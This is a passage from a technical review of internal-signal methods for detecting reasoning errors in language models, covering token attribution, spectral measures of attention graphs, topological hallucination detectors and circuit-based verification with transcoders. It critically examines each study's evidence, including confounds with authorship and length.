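Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, found almost no difference in where attribution fell between right and wrong answers. They tested a diffusion language model with 355 million parameters. This type of model starts from masked text and fills it in over many rounds, instead of writing from left to right. In each puzzle, the model had to decide which of two invented categories a character belonged to by following a chain of two to five facts, such as "every lorpus is a numpus", among many irrelevant ones.

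One hypothesis was that wrong answers came from drawing on the irrelevant facts. The test measured how much of the attribution favouring the correct option fell on the correct chain. This share was 0.150 above chance when the model was right and 0.138 above when it was wrong. As an error detector, it had an AUROC of 0.52, which is not significantly different from guessing.

When the model was wrong, attribution was also more concentrated on the facts it cited in its reasoning than on the other facts in the puzzle. Where the cited chain differed from the correct one, neither chain had significantly more attribution. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the errors come from how the model uses the facts, not from which facts it attends to.

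This is only indirect evidence against a last-step signal. The scores are for facts in the prompt, not steps in a chain of thought, and the model is small and works differently from most language models. There are also only 69 wrong answers, too few to rule out an AUROC of about 0.6.

The average size of the attribution was somewhat larger for wrong answers (4.13) than for right ones (3.55), even though its location was nearly the same. The difference in size was not statistically significant overall. If it is real, it matters for the slopes above, because slopes fitted to raw scores could differ between right and wrong answers even when the shape is identical.

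### Three explanations

Suppose that wrong answers do sometimes rest more on the last step. There are at least three possible reasons, and they have different implications for a detector. The tennis-ball problem, where the answer should be 5 + 2 × 3 = 11, can illustrate each one. (The last column is what one would expect from deleting steps, not a measurement.)

| Explanation | Steps in the wrong trace | Expected attribution |
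|---|---|---|
| The model loses an earlier result | 5 balls; 2 × 3 = 6; 5 + 2 = 7 | Mostly on the last step |
| The model carries an early error forward | 5 balls; 2 × 4 = 8; 5 + 8 = 13 | Much like a right trace |
| The last step simply contains the answer | 5 balls; 2 × 3 = 6; 5 + 6 = 12 | Mostly on the last step |

**The last step contains the answer.** This probably explains much of what Ferrao and colleagues found. A model can copy its answer from the final calculation whether that calculation is right or wrong, so the last step should score highly in both cases. Wei and colleagues also found that the first and last steps had special influence, but they didn't separate right from wrong answers.

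Deleting a step could also produce a gap between right and wrong traces. If "5 + 6 = 11" is deleted from a right trace, the model can work out 11 again from the earlier lines. If "5 + 6 = 12" is deleted from the wrong trace, the model will probably also work out 11, and the probability of "12" drops sharply. The wrong last step then gets a higher score, even though the model had not lost track of anything. This gap would be a real signal, but only for errors made at the very end.

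Such late errors seem to be common in models that do not reason at length. Du and colleagues tracked how likely Qwen3 models were, after each step, to reach the final answer they eventually gave. In wrong traces from models with extended reasoning switched off, the step that stated the answer was the one that most often changed this probability substantially. In 48% to 56% of these traces, a single step accounted for at least half of the rise towards the wrong answer. With extended reasoning switched on, a single step accounted for that much of the rise in only 24% of the smallest model's wrong traces, and in 59% the probability rose gradually.

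Several studies suggest that long traces usually fail because the model makes an early error and carries it forward. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to mark the invalid steps in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to competition problems, and people checked the marks. Over 85% of the points where valid reasoning turned invalid came in the first 30% of the trace. The text after the mistake was usually coherent and consistent with it.

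Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, examined 484 wrong traces from four models and found that 89% contained an early wrong commitment that the model never revised. They then cut traces at different points and let the model continue. With GPT-OSS-20B, 17.5% of the restarts reached the right answer when the cut came just before the commitment, but only 6.7% did when it came later, when the model was already trying to check itself. The restarts are stronger evidence than the 89% figure alone, because they show that the early text made a right answer less likely.

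*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* tests the same effect by inserting an error. The researchers count everything before the model first writes "Alternatively" as the first step, so first steps are long. They took the conclusion of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 94.8% of the problems this way. When they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10, it solved 28.5%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

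Natural errors reduce accuracy less. The same researchers collected 53 hard problems, each with a wrong first step that one model had written and two models had failed to recover from. When models had to continue from that step, most lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points, while the largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing. Accuracy had limited room to fall, because even the best model solved only 47.2% of the problems.

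Other work also suggests that strong models often recover from errors. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), inserted arithmetic errors reduced accuracy by 18% on average, but by only 7% for GPT 5.2 and 3% for Qwen3-235B. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) finds that most wrong steps in reasoning models' traces do not lead to a wrong answer.

When a model carries an error forward, a detector based on last-step share will probably miss it. Xu and colleagues give two examples. In one competition problem, the model's solution covered only rhombuses aligned with the axes, omitting rotated ones. The later steps were consistent with this premise and the saliency patterns looked healthy, but the answer was wrong. In another, the model dropped an absolute value in the third step, and the next three steps followed correctly from the mistake. StepFlow did not help in either case because it only preserved the wrong result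 more reliably.

Errors of this kind may be easier to find in the content of the early steps. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests how well models infer the best explanation for some evidence, reports that wrong traces contain more unresolved contradictions than correct ones, from the first steps onward.

**The model loses an earlier result.** This explanation would make attribution most useful, because the failure is itself a missing dependence on an earlier step. The dropped term of 36 sin θ is a clear case, and the StepFlow gains suggest there are many others. But nobody has shown what share of wrong answers arises this way. A good test would sort wrong traces by where the first error occurs and whether the model had already worked out the result it needed, and compare last-step share between the groups. Ferrao and colleagues did not record where the errors were.

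In some wrong traces, the answer may not come from the steps. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classifies 697 wrong traces from counting tasks. In 434 (62%), the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some traces described the counting without doing it, and others confirmed a number that the model had written before it began to count. Deleting steps from these traces might barely affect the answer, so all the scores would be close to zero. Rescaling the scores to sum to one would hide this, and could make a tiny influence from the last step look like heavy reliance on it.

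## Do whole attention maps differ when the reasoning is wrong?

A detector can summarise all the attention in a text with a few numbers instead of working out how much each step contributed. This avoids splitting the text into steps and needs only one forward pass. The largest reported differences between correct and incorrect reasoning are in formal mathematical proofs, but these may partly reflect who wrote the proof. The differences are much smaller in ordinary chains of thought.

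### From an attention map to a graph

An *attention map* is the table of attention weights in one head, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to. To turn the map into a graph, researchers treat each token as a point and connect every pair of tokens, weighting each connection by the average of the attention in both directions. Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so this average is half the attention that the later token gives to the earlier one.

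Suppose 0.4 of token 2's attention goes to token 1, while 0.2 of token 3's attention goes to token 1 and 0.4 goes to token 2. The rest of each token's attention goes to itself and doesn't affect the connection weights, which are 0.2 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.2 between tokens 2 and 3, and 0.1 between tokens 1 and 3.

The *graph Laplacian* is a matrix that holds this information. Each diagonal entry is the sum of one token's connection weights, and every other entry is minus the weight between two tokens:

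| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Token 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Token 3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The eigenvectors of this matrix are basic patterns of values over the tokens. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how much the pattern changes between connected tokens.

| Pattern over tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.4 |
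| 1, −2, 1 | 0.6 |

The *Fiedler value* is the second-smallest eigenvalue, here 0.4, and it measures how well connected the graph is. If token 3 shifted all its attention from token 1 to itself, the Fiedler value would fall to 0.2. If token 3 attended only to itself, the graph would split into two pieces and the value would be 0.

The *high-frequency energy ratio* (HFER) also uses the model's internal state at each token, which is a long list of numbers but is simplified here to one number per token. Any three numbers are a mixture of the three patterns above. HFER is the share of the mixture's total sum of squares that comes from patterns with high eigenvalues. If only the last pattern counts as high, the values 1, 2, 3 have an HFER of 0 because they contain none of it. The values 3, 0, 3 are the sum of 2, 2, 2 and 1, −2, 1, whose squares sum to 12 and 6, so their HFER is 6/18, or 0.33.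 HFER is therefore low when tokens that attend strongly to each other have similar internal states.

### Valid and invalid proofs

Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, tested whether such numbers can distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones. The test used 454 proofs of competition problems in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check. The attention maps came from seven open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, as they read the finished proofs, not as they wrote proofs themselves. A threshold on one measure in one layer decided whether each proof counted as valid.

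Valid proofs generally had a lower HFER. In one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 0.170 for valid proofs and 0.333 for invalid ones. Noël measures such differences with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Its absolute value here was 3.00, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.98 if both groups followed bell curves of equal width.

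The accuracy depends on how Noël chose the measure, layer and threshold:

| How the settings were chosen | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| On the same proofs used for testing | 85.9% to 95.6% |
| Nested cross-validation | 82.8% to 85.9% |
| A single split with a separate test set | 73.6% to 83.5% |

Nested cross-validation divides the data into five parts, chooses all settings on four, and tests on the fifth, repeating until each part has been the test set. This gives a fairer estimate than the one in the first row, where the settings could fit chance patterns in the test data. Always guessing "invalid" would score about 57%.

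The effect was much larger for short proofs. With Llama-3.1-8B, *d* was 6.69 for proofs with a single command, but 1.31 for those with seven or more, which made up almost half the data. Accuracy stayed between 91% and 98% across five groups of proofs of different lengths. This suggests that length alone does not explain the results, although the paper does not give the share of valid proofs in each group.

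The attention patterns of valid proofs vary between models. A threshold from Llama-3.1-8B scored only 49% to 52% on three other models, so each model needs its own calibration, which Noël estimates takes about 50 labelled examples. The difference between valid and invalid proofs can also reverse between layers. *Smoothness*, another measure in the study, is high when internal states vary little between connected tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, valid proofs were smoother than invalid ones in the first layer but less smooth a few layers later.

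By definition, smoothness must lie between 0 and 1, but the reported averages for invalid proofs include 1.005 in one model and −0.144 in another, so the calculation can't match the definition. This matters because the largest effect in the main results, a *d* of 3.30 for Phi-3.5-mini, uses smoothness.

Smoothness also worked best for Mistral-7B, and Noël attributes this to the model's sliding window, which lets each token attend only to the previous 4,096 tokens. But the proofs are typically under 1,000 tokens long, so the window wouldn't exclude any tokens and can't explain the difference.

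### Validity or authorship?

A more serious problem is that people wrote all 154 of the originally valid proofs, while models wrote all 300 invalid ones. A method that only distinguished human writing from model writing would have classified every proof correctly.

Noël then changed some of the labels. Noël inspected proofs that the spectral method had classed as valid but Lean had rejected, and often found that the method was right. For example, Lean ran out of time on a correct one-line proof that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Noël concludes that the method detects "Platonic validity", meaning that the reasoning is coherent whether or not Lean accepts it.

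The main results use the revised labels, which makes the evaluation circular. The method's own verdicts determined which labels were considered for revision, and each revision turned an apparent error into a success. The number of relabelled proofs also varied from 33 to 51 depending on which model processed them, although a proof's validity doesn't depend on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 39 changed labels are 8.6% of the data, so they could account for most of the difference between its best accuracy of 94.1% and about 85.5% on the original labels.

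Even with the revised labels, a method that only recognised human writing would score 89% to 93%, which is higher than the spectral method's score in nested cross-validation.

Noël offers two controls and an audit in response. The first control used only model-written proofs, comparing 16 that Lean had rejected for technical reasons with 16 that contained real logical errors. The Fiedler value in the last layer differed between the groups, with a *d* of 1.30, but the other measures showed no significant difference. Noël calls this "suggestive but not definitive", partly because the groups were small. The 16 proofs rejected for technical reasons were also "reclaimed", the paper's term for proofs relabelled after the spectral method had classed them as valid. If the method helped select them, its scores should differ somewhat between the groups.

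The second control is better. Noël took human-written proofs and made 40 faulty versions by deleting steps or inserting the wrong lemmas, so the style stayed largely the same. All eight combinations of measure and layer that Noël checked showed a significant change. The table compares this control with the original test, using HFER in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B.

| Comparison | HFER, valid proofs | HFER, invalid proofs | *d* |
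|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, revised labels | 0.332 | 0.450 | 2.66 |
| Human proofs and faulty versions | 0.331 | 0.378 | 1.10 |

The difference shrinks by more than half, to a *d* of 1.10. Under the same bell-curve assumption, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78, which would still be useful. The faulty versions may be harder to detect than model-written failures, so authorship may not explain the whole reduction. But any edit could make a proof look less natural to a model, even if the logic stayed valid. Testing harmless edits, such as replacing one suitable lemma with another, would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the error itself.

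Two raters audited 51 relabelled proofs and agreed well on why Lean had rejected them. They judged 37.3% valid apart from minor structural issues. Another 27.5% had failed because of missing imports or similar technical problems, and 13.7% had timed out. These results support many of the new labels, but in another 13.7% the model had admitted that its proof was incomplete, so those proofs should have kept their original label. The audit also covered only proofs that the method had classed as valid, so it can't show how many sound proofs the method missed.

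### Choosing among 16 proofs

The best evidence for the spectral method is probably a test in which one model wrote every proof, so a score couldn't succeed by detecting the author. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 proofs for each problem, and different scores were then used to select one of them. The main alternative to the spectral score was log-probability, which measures how likely the text is under the model that wrote it.

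| Score used to choose | Problems with a correct choice | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.4% | |
| Log-probability | 29.8% | 0.979 |
| Uncertainty about each token | 30.4% | 0.971 |
| HFER | 34.2% | 0.962 |
| HFER and log-probability together | 37.1% | 0.988 |

HFER had the lowest AUROC of the four scores, but choosing proofs by HFER gave better ones than choosing by log-probability. Noël says this is because HFER penalises incoherent proofs that log-probability favours for their fluency. A score can also get a high AUROC by ranking proofs of easy problems above proofs of hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing between 16 proofs of the same problem.

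The result held for Phi-3.5-mini, where selecting proofs by HFER gave a correct one for 37.8% of problems, compared with 31.2% for log-probability. Combining the two scores did better than either alone, which suggests that attention contains some information that the probabilities do not. But the paper reports no margins of error, and if the test used all 488 problems in the collection, a lead of 4.4 percentage points is about 21 problems. It also doesn't report how often at least one of the 16 proofs was correct, so it is unclear how close HFER came to the best possible result.

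### Ordinary chains of thought

The spectral signal was much weaker for reasoning in ordinary language, which is the kind language models usually write. Noël tested Llama-3.2-1B on 227 such chains of thought for competition mathematics. The largest *d* fell from 3.02 on the Lean proofs to 0.78, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. The best measure was now the Fiedler value in a late layer.

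On a set of 106 traces, half of them right, the method was 68.4% accurate. On all 227 traces, it was 77.1% accurate, which is one trace better than always guessing the more common outcome (76.6%). Noël does not describe a separate test set for this experiment, and choosing the best of many measures and layers usually makes a method look more accurate than it is. In the limitations section, Noël accordingly restricts the paper's claims to formal proofs.

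Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, found a simpler signal in *attention entropy*, which is high when a token spreads its attention widely. Unlike the entropy of attribution over steps, it is not rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Their main finding is that when Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions, entropy tended to vary more during wrong answers than during right ones. Average entropy often did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Two answers can have the same average but vary by different amounts. For example, if the entropy at four points is 2, 2, 2, 2 in one answer and 1, 3, 1, 3 in another, both average 2, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

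Wang and colleagues tested this on school science questions (SciQ), mathematics problems (MathQA) and logic puzzles (LogiQA). They asked the model to recall relevant facts before analysing the question, and compared entropy at 101 evenly spaced points in each answer. In a lower and an upper layer, the variability was significantly higher for wrong answers on all three sets. In a middle layer, the difference was significant only for mathematics and logic.

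They did not present this as a detector, but their effect sizes for the science questions convert directly into AUROC.

| Layer | Effect size (Cliff's delta) | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Middle | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Upper | 0.45 | 0.73 |

*Cliff's delta* is the probability that a random wrong answer has the higher value minus the probability that a random right one does. Adding one and halving the result gives the AUROC. AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73 are respectable for a single measure that needs no training, but they come from the set that depends most on recalling facts. The paper gives no effect sizes for mathematics and logic, where a signal would be stronger evidence about reasoning.

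Length could also produce some of this difference. The highest possible entropy is the logarithm of the number of tokens available, so it rises as the answer gets longer. The maximum rises by 0.69 if the context grows from 100 to 200 tokens during an answer, and by 1.61 if it grows from 100 to 500. If wrong answers are longer, their entropy can vary more. Sampling 101 points from each answer doesn't remove this effect.

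### Factual errors and code errors

Most other work on whole attention maps concerns factual claims or computer code, not chains of thought. Much of it builds on two earlier measures. According to *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026), Chuang and colleagues introduced the *lookback ratio* in 2024 to measure how strongly a model attends to the relevant input while it writes an answer. In 2025, Binkowski and colleagues gave a classifier the eigenvalues of attention maps and of their Laplacians, whereas Noël singles out one eigenvalue, the Fiedler value.

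Newer methods use topology, the study of how things connect, including whether they form separate pieces or loops. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) presents TOHA, a method for detecting answers that the supplied documents do not support. TOHA defines the distance between two tokens as one minus the attention between them. It then finds the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens.

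For example, suppose the first word of an answer gives 0.7 of its attention to one prompt token, and the second gives 0.8 to the first word. The links have lengths 0.3 and 0.2, an average of 0.25 per word. If the most attention either word gave to any prompt token were 0.1, the link to the prompt would have length 0.9 and the average would rise to 0.55. TOHA treats such a loose connection to the prompt as a warning sign. It averages this score over at most ten attention heads, chosen using a small set of labelled answers.

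HalluZig keeps only the strongest connections in the attention graph and records the layers at which each loop of connections appears and disappears. Samaga and colleagues expected false answers to produce many short-lived loops and factual answers to produce longer-lasting ones. A classifier trained on these records outperformed one that looked at each layer separately. Using only the first 70% of the layers preserved over 98% of the full method's F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct.

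In *CodeTD*, Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) applied a measure like TOHA's to the connection between a programming task and the code a model writes for it. They trained a classifier on scores from every head and layer to distinguish code that passed its tests from code that failed. They kept all solutions to the same problem in the same split, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising a problem from training.

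| Method | What counts as an error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TOHA | An answer or summary that the documents do not support | 0.56 to 0.96 with two 7-billion-parameter models |
| HalluZig | A false or unsupported claim | 0.64 to 0.83 with its best version |
| CodeTD | Code that fails its tests | 0.68 to 0.84 on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks |

The ranges are wide because results depend heavily on the task. With Mistral-7B, TOHA reached 0.96 on questions about short passages but 0.60 on news summaries. The HalluZig figures are the best of several runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. Topological methods do not always improve on the older eigenvalue features, which scored slightly higher than HalluZig on one set of factual questions with Llama-3.1-8B, and higher than CodeTD on BigCodeBench with StarCoder2-7B.

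CodeTD is the closest of these to reasoning, since about 78% of the faulty programs had logical errors rather than syntax or execution errors. Using CodeTD to choose among several programs that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote for the same task raised the share of correct choices from 39.1% with random selection to 56.7%. For Magicoder, the share rose only from 72.5% to 74.3%.

CodeTD transferred less well. When Voronkova and colleagues trained it on one collection of simple programming problems and tested it on another, its AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.80. With Magicoder, it scored 0.57 in one direction, while log-probability scored 0.70.

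It is also unclear what the CodeTD classifier has learned. By the paper's definition, a high score means that the code is poorly connected to the prompt, but in a later passage a low score means this. The classifier learns from labelled examples whether high or low scores indicate incorrect code, so the mistake does not affect its accuracy. But it makes that accuracy weaker evidence that code goes wrong when attention drifts away from the task.

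TOHA and CodeTD both measure how closely an output stays tied to its prompt. This approach suits errors where the correct information is in the prompt but the model doesn't use it. But a model can make an arithmetic mistake while attending to all the right numbers, so methods that detect unsupported claims well may not work as well on errors in chains of thought.

### Sharp attention and wrong answers

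In models that process images, researchers can see which part of a picture receives attention, and diffuse attention is often a sign of difficulty. In *Attention Maps Know When to Think*, Cho, Jun and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to locate objects from indirect descriptions. Attention entropy over the image was higher on examples where the model did badly. Entropy also predicted whether a chain of thought would improve the result, with an AUROC of 0.87. When attention was already concentrated, writing a chain of thought tended to make the result worse.

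But models can attend to the right evidence and still answer incorrectly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that the deep layers of vision-language models concentrate on the few regions that contain the evidence, yet the models often answer incorrectly. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models miscounted in pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as animals with three legs, even though Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the relevant details. The paper attributes the errors to memorised knowledge overriding what is in the image.

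Neither a detector that treats diffuse attention as a warning nor one that checks whether the model attended to the right evidence would flag these answers. Similarly, Aswal and Hudelot's text model drew on the correct facts almost equally in right and wrong answers.

How much a model attends to the correct option still gives some indication of whether its answer is right. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) measured attention to each option in 200 multiple-choice visual puzzles. When models answered correctly, the correct option received an average score of 0.24 and the others 0.16. When they answered incorrectly, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.18 and 0.17. The correlation between attention to the correct option and accuracy was 0.34.

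Sinha and colleagues conclude that models attend to the right parts of a puzzle but can't reason about them. The scores for wrong answers do not fit this conclusion well, because the models did not favour the correct option in those cases. The quarter of puzzles where the correct option received most attention supports it better, because accuracy there was still well below the human level of about 80%.

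The strongest evidence that models don't make full use of what they attend to comes from an intervention. *Seeing but Not Believing* used attention in the deep layers to find the relevant part of each image, then highlighted that part for the model. This consistently improved the answers without further training.

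## Do graphs of the computation or of the argument reveal errors?

Attention weights show where a model gets its information, but not how it uses that information. Researchers have therefore tried two kinds of graph that cover more of the process. Zhao and colleagues used graphs of the computation inside the model to detect wrong arithmetic steps, with an AUROC of 0.925. The other kind of graph shows how the written steps depend on one another. It needs only the text of the trace, and it predicts wrong answers a few percentage points better than length alone. In both cases, the pattern of connections seems to matter less for predicting errors than one might expect.

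### From layers to features

Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. MLP layers are hard to interpret because many of their units are active at once. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained *transcoders* to imitate these layers. A transcoder has many more units, called *features*, but only a few are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature responds to, such as multiplication.

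He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, write a transcoder as two equations:

*f* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)  and  *m* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

- *x* is the list of numbers that the model holds for a token before the layer.
- *f* is the list of feature activations, almost all of them zero.
- σ sets every activation to zero except the largest ones.
- *m* is the transcoder's imitation of the layer's output.
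- *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are learned in training.

In the version that Zhao and colleagues trained, each layer has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active for any one token.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used a variant of the transcoder to build *attribution graphs*. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens, and each edge estimates how much one node directly influences another. The graph also has *error nodes*, which represent whatever a transcoder failed to reproduce. The method treats the model's attention weights as fixed, so the input to each feature becomes a simple sum (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). For example, if a multiplication feature receives 0.6 from another feature, 0.3 from the token "×" and −0.1 from an error node, its input is 0.8 plus a constant. Those three contributions are the weights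 of its incoming edges.

Holding the attention weights fixed means the graph can't show why the model attended to one number and not another, so an error in what it attends to appears only through its effect on later features.

### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

Zhao and colleagues call their detector Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, or CRV. It works in four stages:

1. Train a transcoder for each of the 32 MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and put the transcoders in place of the layers.
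2. Build an attribution graph for each step of a trace, taken at the step's last token. A graph has up to 4,096 features and up to 10 possible next tokens.
3. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and describe it with a fixed list of statistics.
4. Give the statistics to a gradient boosting classifier, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

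The statistics fall into three families:

| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Global | Number of active features; probability of the most likely next token; entropy of the next-token probabilities |
| Node | Average and highest activation; influence of error nodes; number of active features in each layer |
| Topological | Density of connections; hubs; separate pieces; shortest path from an input token to the output |

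Next-token probability and entropy are ordinary measures of confidence, so CRV is not purely an attribution method.

The classifier needs many labelled steps, and the three datasets hold about 291,000. For logic and arithmetic, the researchers kept a label only when a larger Llama model and a program agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model and reviewed some labels manually. The table compares CRV with the best competing method on each measure.

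| Steps | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best other | False positive rate at 95% recall, CRV | Same, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79% | 88% |
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37% | 63% |
| GSM8K | 0.702 | 0.626 | 80% | 86% |

CRV's best competitors by AUROC were confidence scores computed from the model's output. These need no training, while CRV learned from thousands of labelled examples, which should give it an advantage. The probes in the comparison were also trained on labels but scored only 0.53 to 0.56, although probes do far better in other studies.

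The arithmetic result is strong, but the GSM8K result is much less useful. Among 1,000 GSM8K steps, about 66 are wrong. At 95% recall, CRV catches 63 of them but also flags about 740 correct steps, so 8% of the steps it flags are wrong, compared with 6.6% if steps were flagged at random.

In another experiment, the researchers built the graph earlier, at the last token before the step in question. The AUROC for arithmetic fell from 0.925 to 0.860, as expected if CRV detects something about how the model carried out the step. For GSM8K it stayed at 0.70, so whatever CRV detects there is already present before the model writes the step. That signal may indicate that a hard step is coming more than it reflects the mistake itself.

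### Strong features or a telling shape?

Zhao and colleagues describe the graphs of wrong steps as having distinct "structural fingerprints". To find out which statistics mattered, they removed one family at a time and retested on arithmetic:

| Statistics used | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.925 | 37% |
| All but topological | 0.909 | 39% |
| All but global | 0.896 | 45% |
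| All but node | 0.883 | 49% |

Removing the topological statistics, which describe the form of the graph, hurt the detector least. Much of the signal therefore seems to lie in how strongly features fire and how much they influence the output, rather than in how they connect. But influence scores also depend on the graph's edges, so these can't be fully separated. The families of statistics also overlap a lot, since the detector still reached 0.883 without its most useful family. Training a detector on the topological statistics alone would be a better test.

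The total number of active features was one of the statistics that differed most between right and wrong steps, but it may mostly measure the length of the text. Each token can add at most 4,096 active features, 128 in each of 32 layers. If the count covers all the text so far, it rises almost in proportion to the text's length.

The choice of classifier made little difference. Logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the statistics, scored slightly higher than gradient boosting on Boolean logic (0.764) and GSM8K (0.738), and slightly lower on arithmetic (0.895).

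In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, a separate group (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the shape of attribution graphs more directly. They had Llama 3 8B answer questions by combining several retrieved passages. They merged all the features at each token, so that the graph connects tokens, and compared the graphs of 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of three question sets. Graphs of right answers had longer paths and more connections per token, and influence was less concentrated on a single hub. Graphs from Qwen3 8B also differed clearly between right and wrong answers.

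Guo and colleagues then trained a classifier on the type of each token, its connections, the edge weights and these overall measures. It predicted whether an answer was right more accurately than the model did when asked to judge its own answer, by an average of 11.5%. This is better evidence than the CRV ablation that a graph's form carries some information about whether an answer is right, because the classifier was not given feature activations. But the study compared the classifier only with self-judgement. It did not include a baseline based on length, even though path length, density and the number of connections all depend on the number of tokens.

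### Moving to other tasks

CRV works poorly on tasks it was not trained on. Each row of the table is a classifier, and each column is a test set.

| Trained on | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best untrained score | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

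The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on GSM8K, although GSM8K problems are mostly arithmetic written in words. A confidence score that needs no training did better. Two of the results are below 0.5, which means the classifier tended to rate correct steps as more suspect than wrong ones.

Training on all three sets restored performance on arithmetic and GSM8K, but on Boolean logic it recovered only about a quarter of the performance that the arithmetic-trained classifier had lost. One classifier can therefore learn several kinds of error at once, but these results don't show that it would recognise a kind it has never seen, which oversight of unfamiliar tasks would require.

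*CodeCircuit* applies nearly the same method to lines of code written by Gemma 2 2B, using GPT-4o to label which lines were wrong. Zheng Zhao, the first author of the CRV paper, is one of its two lead authors, so it is not an independent replication. When He and colleagues trained and tested on the same programming language, the AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java. Across languages it fell to between 0.53 and 0.62. They call this robust generalisation because every score beats one simple confidence measure, but 0.53 is close to chance, and the C++ and Java tasks were translations of the Python problems.

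Two-dimensional plots of the statistics also show opposite layouts in the two studies. In the CRV data, wrong steps form a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones, while in the code data, correct lines cluster inside the spread of wrong ones. He et al. call their result consistent with the earlier one, but if anything the difference suggests that each task needs its own boundary.

### Repairing a calculation

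An advantage of features over raw activations is that researchers can change a single feature and see what happens. Zhao and colleagues tried this on 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), where Llama had multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7. CRV flagged the wrong step, and the classifier's most important statistics showed an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced this to one feature in the last layer, strongly associated with multiplication. When they reran the model up to the error and held that feature at zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer.

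They also fixed an error by amplifying a feature. Given −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model correctly computed 41 inside the brackets, but then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature just before this step, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

These repairs are causal evidence that the two features can change which operation the model performs, and none of the attention studies offers anything as specific. But the evidence covers only two features in two problems, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. To learn how often such a repair works, one would need to try it on a random sample of flagged steps and count the failures. One would also need to suppress the same feature in correct steps to see how many become incorrect.

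The repairs provide even less evidence about whether CRV could correct errors without help. Multiplication was too strong in one problem and too weak in the other, and the researchers could tell which because they knew the correct next step. A feature in the last layer also affects the next token almost directly, so setting it to zero may only have stopped the model from writing "multiply", without repairing whatever had gone wrong earlier.

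He and colleagues report a similar repair in code, also in a single case. Gemma wrote a binary search that could loop forever because it set the upper limit to the midpoint instead of one below it. Suppressing one feature made Gemma write the correct line.

### What the method costs

CRV takes far too much computation for routine use. Zhao and colleagues used 32 high-end GPUs to train the transcoders, and each step then needs its own graph. They built the graphs with *circuit-tracer*, a public tool that computes the direct effect of every active feature on the others. This takes one backward pass per node, or up to about 4,100 for a single step. They estimate that CRV takes orders of magnitude more computation in total than simpler detectors, and present it as an instrument for studying errors.

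The graphs also describe a replacement model that only approximates the original. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of *Circuit Tracing*, the paper's largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts. Error nodes can correct the difference for a particular input, but only by adding back unexplained computation.

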